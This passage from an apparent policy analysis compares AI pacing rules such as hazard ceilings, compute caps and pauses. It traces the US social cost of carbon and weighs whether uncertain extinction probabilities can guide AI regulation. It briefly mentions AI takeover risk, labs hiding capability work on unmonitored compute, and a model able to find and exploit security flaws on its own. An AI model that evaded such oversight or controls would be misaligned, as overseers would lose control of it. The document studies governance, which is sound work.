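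The specific thresholds mostly restate the inputs. Suppose the AI Futures Project had guessed that its hypothetical regime would cut the risk to 60 percent instead of 40 percent. The refitted model would then give a monthly reduction of 3.6 percent. With the same ceiling, the minimum learning time would be 31.5 months, which is longer than the deadline allows, so the two promises that were feasible together under the original guess could no longer both be kept.

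Like the damage figure for 6°C in DICE, the very low risks under learn-then-replay are extrapolations. The group's two risk figures correspond to safety knowledge of 1.55 at full speed and 2.58 after the pause. The 8 percent and 2 percent results use levels well beyond that range, 4.7 and 6.8.

At least one member of the group would reject the extrapolation. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The AI Futures Project had earlier recommended a far longer delay in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

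### A cap on hazard or a cap on compute

A ceiling on monthly hazard does little to limit total risk. A hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to 1.48, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, which is higher than the risk at full speed. Learn-then-replay is much safer because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

Gan also simulates a lab that develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling and then slows down just enough to stay within it. The chance of catastrophe is 65 percent, although the AI Futures Project had guessed that such a regime would lower it to about 40 percent. The lab slows down only near the end, when its models are already so dangerous that each month of waiting adds a lot of risk. The table compares this rule with others. Each rule except the last delays development by up to a year, and full speed always carries a 75 percent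 risk.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe, main scenario | If safety research is a quarter as productive | If danger continues after the period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% | 11% |
| One-year pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 65% | 99.5% | 23% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 68% | 87% | 45% |
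| More safety compute, taken from customers | 46% | 68% | 42% |

Rules that slow development early do best in the main scenario, where knowledge gained from weak models protects fully against strong ones. The AI Futures Project had argued in August that extra time is most valuable late in development, when smarter AI can help with safety research. Gan tests this idea too, by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to start a year's pause then moves from the first month to the ninth, but waiting only reduces the risk from 30 percent to 27.

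The last rule in the table doesn't delay AI. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that moving compute from customers to safety early on could cut a 75 percent risk to 51 percent, or a 25 percent risk to 14 percent, while keeping lost services within a set limit.

By November 2026 the AI Futures Project's own blog had moved away from caps on risk. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that assessors under commercial pressure would probably approve dangerous models. This argument is a serious problem for Gan's ceiling, which assumes that someone can measure the hazard.

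Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting compute instead. Companies would publish how they use their compute, auditors would check the figures, and capability research would get a limited share. In their example disclosure, capability research takes 64 percent. They estimate that capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by about a year, but they say this is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

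elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider such caps about as good as restricting AI research to older models, or slightly better. Gan's main scenario favours limits on compute much more strongly, but partly because it assumes that the danger ends when the period does. The gap between the two rules narrows from 52 percentage points to 34 if it doesn't.

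### Compliance, rivals and the aftermath

In Gan's model, the lab obeys whatever rule the regulator sets. In practice, a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. In supplements to the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that strong auditing could limit the error in the published figures to about 6 percent. But research speed in Gan's model depends on the square root of compute, so a lab that secretly used 6 percent of its compute for capability research during the learning year would still do that research at 35 percent of its usual speed.

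Honest labs could break the rule too, because much safety research also makes models more capable. If a fifth of safety compute has this effect, the lab that slows down only at the ceiling ends up with a risk of 99 percent instead of 65 percent.

The model represents the rival only through the leader's fixed one-year lead. With the same ceiling, the required productivity would be 0.72 if the lead were six months and 0.41 if it were two years. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months of research, so it may lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. The lead also depends on what the leader does. A lab that stopped serving customers would give Chinese developers less to copy, but a rival that saw a chance to catch up might spend more on doing so.

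The main scenario stops counting danger once AI can beat the best experts, on the assumption that such a system, if still under control, can help make its successors safe. Under learn-then-replay at a productivity of 0.69, the final model's state hazard is about 0.025 a month when the period ends. Another year of use at that level would raise the total chance of catastrophe from 8 percent to 31 percent.

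## Whether uncertain probabilities can guide policy

A government that adopted Gan's ceiling on monthly hazard would write a disputed estimate into law. The United States has done something similar with the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The federal value ranged from $1 to $190 a ton between 2010 and 2023, and there has been no federal value since 2025.

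### The social cost of carbon in US regulation

Prest (2026), in *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis*, traces the federal estimate of the social cost of carbon to a court case. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected a fuel economy rule because the highway safety agency had put no dollar value on carbon emissions. The agency had argued that estimates varied too widely. The court replied that the value of reducing emissions was "certainly not zero", and leaving emissions out of an analysis treats that value as zero. Agencies then needed a number they could defend, and in 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group to provide one.

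| Year | Federal value per ton | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | First joint estimate, with worldwide damage and a 3 percent discount rate |
| 2016 | $36 | Technical updates |
| 2017 to 2020 | $1 to $7 | Only damage inside the United States, discount rates of 3 and 7 percent |
| 2021 | $51 | Return to the 2016 method, adjusted for inflation |
| 2023 | $190 | New models and data, 2 percent discount rate |
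| 2025 | None | The White House considered the estimates too uncertain |

These values are for different years of emissions and different price levels, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences came mostly from choices about whose losses to count and how much weight to give future losses. The congressional watchdog GAO compared two estimates for 2020 that used the same 3 percent discount rate. Counting damage worldwide gave $50 a ton, and counting only damage in the United States gave $7. Raising the discount rate lowered the value further. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's office (2020) noted that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went from a value of $45 to values as low as $1 when it proposed to repeal limits on power plant emissions.

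The rise to $190 had a stronger scientific basis. The EPA used newer studies of how heat affects deaths, harvests, energy use and coasts, and seven outside experts reviewed the result. But Prest attributes a meaningful share of the increase to the lower discount rate. In the EPA's table, a ton emitted in 2020 costs $117 at a rate of 2.5 percent and $337 at 1.5 percent.

Opponents also fought over the number in court. A federal court rejected the values that left out foreign damage, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity. In February 2022 a judge in Louisiana ordered the Biden administration to return to those values, but an appeals court suspended the order a month later. The appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because the states that had sued lacked standing, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, and it never decided whether the number was right.

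In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, ended the uniform federal value. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies not to put a dollar value on emissions, even where courts require them to count the tons. He said the uncertainties were too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public. Michael Greenstone, an economist who worked on the original estimate, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

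Clark's list of uncertainties overlaps with Pindyck's. It includes the discount rate, future growth and the link between warming and economic damage, though Clark also doubts that human emissions are changing the climate at all. Pindyck concluded that governments should cut emissions as insurance, whereas Clark's instructions in effect set the value of the cuts at zero, an approach the court had rejected in 2007. The EPA then went further in February 2026, when it repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle standards that rested on it, according to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. In September it revoked the limits on power plants, as Gross (2026) reports in *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial*.

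The number is still in use elsewhere. Prest counts at least 15 states that have applied it, and Canada and Germany have adopted versions of the EPA's 2023 method. He gives the example of a state choosing between three pieces of equipment, such as heating systems. Option A costs $400 and emits two tons of carbon dioxide, option B costs $500 and emits one ton, and option C costs $800 and emits nothing. Adding $190 for each ton emitted brings the totals to $780, $690 and $800, so the state should choose B.

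The state should choose A if the value is below $100, B if it is between $100 and $300, and C if it is above $300. The federal values before 2023 span a fiftyfold range, but they all lead to the same choice. The state only needs an estimate accurate enough to show which of these three ranges contains the true cost.

### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if a government forbids companies to release open AI models because of a probability, it has to explain where the probability came from. In their view, a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They consider three ways to justify a probability and think all of them fail for extinction from AI.

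Insurers estimate risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as accidents among drivers in the same city. Forecasters have compared AI with the industrial revolution and the extinction of other species, but neither comparison helps much in estimating how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent system. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

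A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They can extrapolate from these to estimate how often large impacts occur, and use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for technological progress or for how governments respond to it.

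That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation anyone might offer, without quantitative models to support it.

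Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a record of past forecasts can't show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives an answer below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

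Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. So people could test forecasters on rare events such as industrial accidents or epidemics, but skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI.

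Narayanan and Kapoor think predictions of AI's abilities or economic effects can be useful, because people can check them. For extinction risk, they want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

A reader replied under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't have to be helpful if the risk is high. This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, which requires a policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. The rule therefore treats the benefit of preventing extinction as zero, much as Clark's instructions do for carbon. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the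 burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom. This answer is reasonable for a ban but weaker for a research grant, which restricts nobody.

Another reader pointed out that climate modellers can describe a world without climate policy, because companies have little reason of their own to cut emissions. AI companies work on control and reliability even without policy, because customers want systems that follow instructions. It is therefore unclear how much safety work people already assume when they estimate a probability of doom, or how much a new policy would change that probability.

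### What forecasters and economists reply

Refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. Suppose a programme costs C, removes a share r of the risk, and would prevent a loss worth V. It is worth funding if the risk is above

p* = C / (r × V)

A government that rejects the programme is acting as if the risk were below p*, or as if the programme would work less well than its supporters expect. If both sides write down their estimates of the risk and of the programme's effectiveness, they can see which one they disagree about.

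A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that when people state their beliefs as probabilities, others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. This has worked for test scores and release dates. It has not yet helped anyone choose between estimates of extinction risk, and in the persuasion tournament, forecasters' estimates of that risk had no clear link to their accuracy.

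In his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh defends cost-benefit analysis of extinction risks. About 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, so a town can use fire records to work out how many firefighters it needs. Leigh accepts that nobody has such records for extinction, but he thinks that without cost-benefit analysis, governments would have no disciplined way to weigh so large a loss. He also sees uncertainty as a reason for more prevention, because people can't learn from an extinction and try again.

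There is some mathematical support for letting uncertain probabilities guide policy. Someone who considers a 0.1 percent risk and a 10 percent risk equally plausible should plan for the average, 5.05 percent. But if they give the higher figure only a 1 in 100 chance of being right, the average falls to about 0.2 percent. The result depends on how much weight the high estimates deserve, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. They compare the more extreme versions of the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however small the chance that God exists.

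Leigh's lecture also shows how a flawed estimate can spread. It repeats Jones's result that spending more than 8 percent of GDP on safety could be justified, although the model behind it compares ten years of benefits with one year of costs. Someone who heard the figure in the lecture would have no reason to suspect a problem. But anyone can find the mistake because Jones published his equations, whereas no one could have checked a vague claim that society should spend "much more".

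### Rules that need no overall probability

An economist who helped the Biden administration estimate the social cost of carbon argues in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* that a future government shouldn't bring the estimate back, because politicians can get almost any value they want by replacing one reasonable assumption with another. But the economist rejects the Trump administration's conclusion, writing that "unquantifiable does not mean small." Governments try to prevent nuclear war without a precise estimate of the damage, and people buy life insurance without knowing exactly how their death would affect others.

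Some governments already work this way. The European Union regulates emissions strictly without giving climate damage a monetary value. The United Kingdom's Parliament made climate targets binding in 2008. The next year, the government stopped using the social cost of carbon to appraise policies and began to value emission cuts in line with its climate targets. Elected politicians chose the goal, so economists could concentrate on finding the cheapest way to reach it.

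The insurance argument, which Pindyck also favours, supports acting against a danger but doesn't determine how much to do. A family can compare the price of life insurance with its income, and insurers set that price from records of past deaths. Nobody sells insurance against extinction, so a government has no market price to help it decide how much protection to buy.

For AI, the most common substitute for an overall probability is a capability threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For models that reach the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model was the first to reach that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access the model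 can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Testers can check a claim like that directly, without first agreeing on the chance of extinction. Deciding afterwards which safeguards are enough is harder. If criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, safeguards that stop 99 percent of them let 10 through, and safeguards that stop 99.9 percent let 1 through. Whoever approves the model has accepted one of those outcomes, even if nobody has written it down. At OpenAI, the company's leaders can approve or reject an internal advisory group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The models of particular harms described earlier could help with this decision, because they address a narrower question than extinction.

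Safety cases have a similar gap. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In aviation, the argument can rest on a numerical standard, since regulators expect a catastrophic system failure less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can defend this figure because they have test results and failure records for the parts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

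### What laws and companies now require

Neither the main laws nor OpenAI's published policies require anyone to state a numerical probability of an AI catastrophe.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to using such probabilities in policy. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to model each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most advanced models, and to estimate its probability and severity. However, the estimate can be qualitative, so a company may call a risk "moderate" instead of giving a percentage. Companies also set their own tiers of acceptable risk, defined mainly by what a model can do.

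California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The numbers in the law determine which companies and harms it covers. TensorFeed reports that it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

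In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the European and Californian rules. The framework uses "systemic risk" to cover both the European term and California's "catastrophic risk". It sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as an event that kills 50, so a company could comply fully without ever estimating the risk of extinction.

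In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed protections for each stage of a model's life: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. A company can do all of this without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap of about 1 percent a month would require outside assessors to estimate that probability.

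Regulators have good reasons not to ask for a percentage yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence on how well current risk management works in practice. According to Computer Weekly, it also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict real-world risk. The report found little systematic data on how common or severe most AI harms are. In a comment released by the news agency AAP alongside the report, one contributor called global frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". Legally requiring a percentage would not by itself produce the evidence to support it.

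### Two decisions with the same uncertain risk

Whether a rough probability is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is between 0.7 and 7 percent, and nobody can narrow it further.

Suppose a government is considering a safety programme that costs 0.1 percent of one year's GDP, or about $31 billion in the United States. The programme would cut the risk by one-hundredth, for example from 5 percent to 4.95 percent. In Jones's model, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so p* in the formula above is 0.001/(0.01 × 120), or 0.083 percent. Every estimate in the range is well above that, so the government should fund the programme whichever one is right.

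It also has to decide whether to allow an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year. In Jones's second model, with risk aversion γ = 2, welfare is 325 without the AI and about 342 × (1 − p) with it, where p is the risk. The AI is worth having only if p is below 4.9 percent, a threshold inside the range.

| Risk of extinction | Benefit per dollar of the safety programme | Welfare with the AI (325 without it) | Best choices |
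|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | $8 | 339 | Fund the programme, allow the AI |
| 3.5% | $42 | 330 | Fund the programme, allow the AI |
| 7% | $84 | 318 | Fund the programme, stop the AI |

The spending decision stays the same across a tenfold range of risk, but the decision about the AI changes when the risk goes from 3.5 to 7 percent. Survey wording alone can shift estimates by that much, as it did in the AI Impacts survey. The 4.9 percent limit is uncertain too, because it depends on risk aversion and on whether AI also lengthens lives.

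The spending decision could still be wrong if the programme achieves much less than its supporters expect. If it removed only one-thousandth of the risk, p* would rise to 0.83 percent, and the programme would no longer be worth its cost at the bottom of the range. With the weaker link between spending and risk in Jones's baseline, p* would be about 2.4 percent. A study of how well safety research works would be more useful for this decision than another survey about extinction.

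The choice about the AI also depends less on the exact risk if the government can delay the AI instead of only allowing or banning it. In the same model, waiting a year is better than going ahead at once if the delay lowers a 3.5 percent risk to 3.37 percent, or a 7 percent risk to 6.94 percent. A delay that removed one twenty-fifth of the risk would therefore be worthwhile in both cases, even though the government still couldn't tell whether it should eventually allow the AI. This calculation assumes that every developer waits and that humanity faces no additional danger in the meantime.
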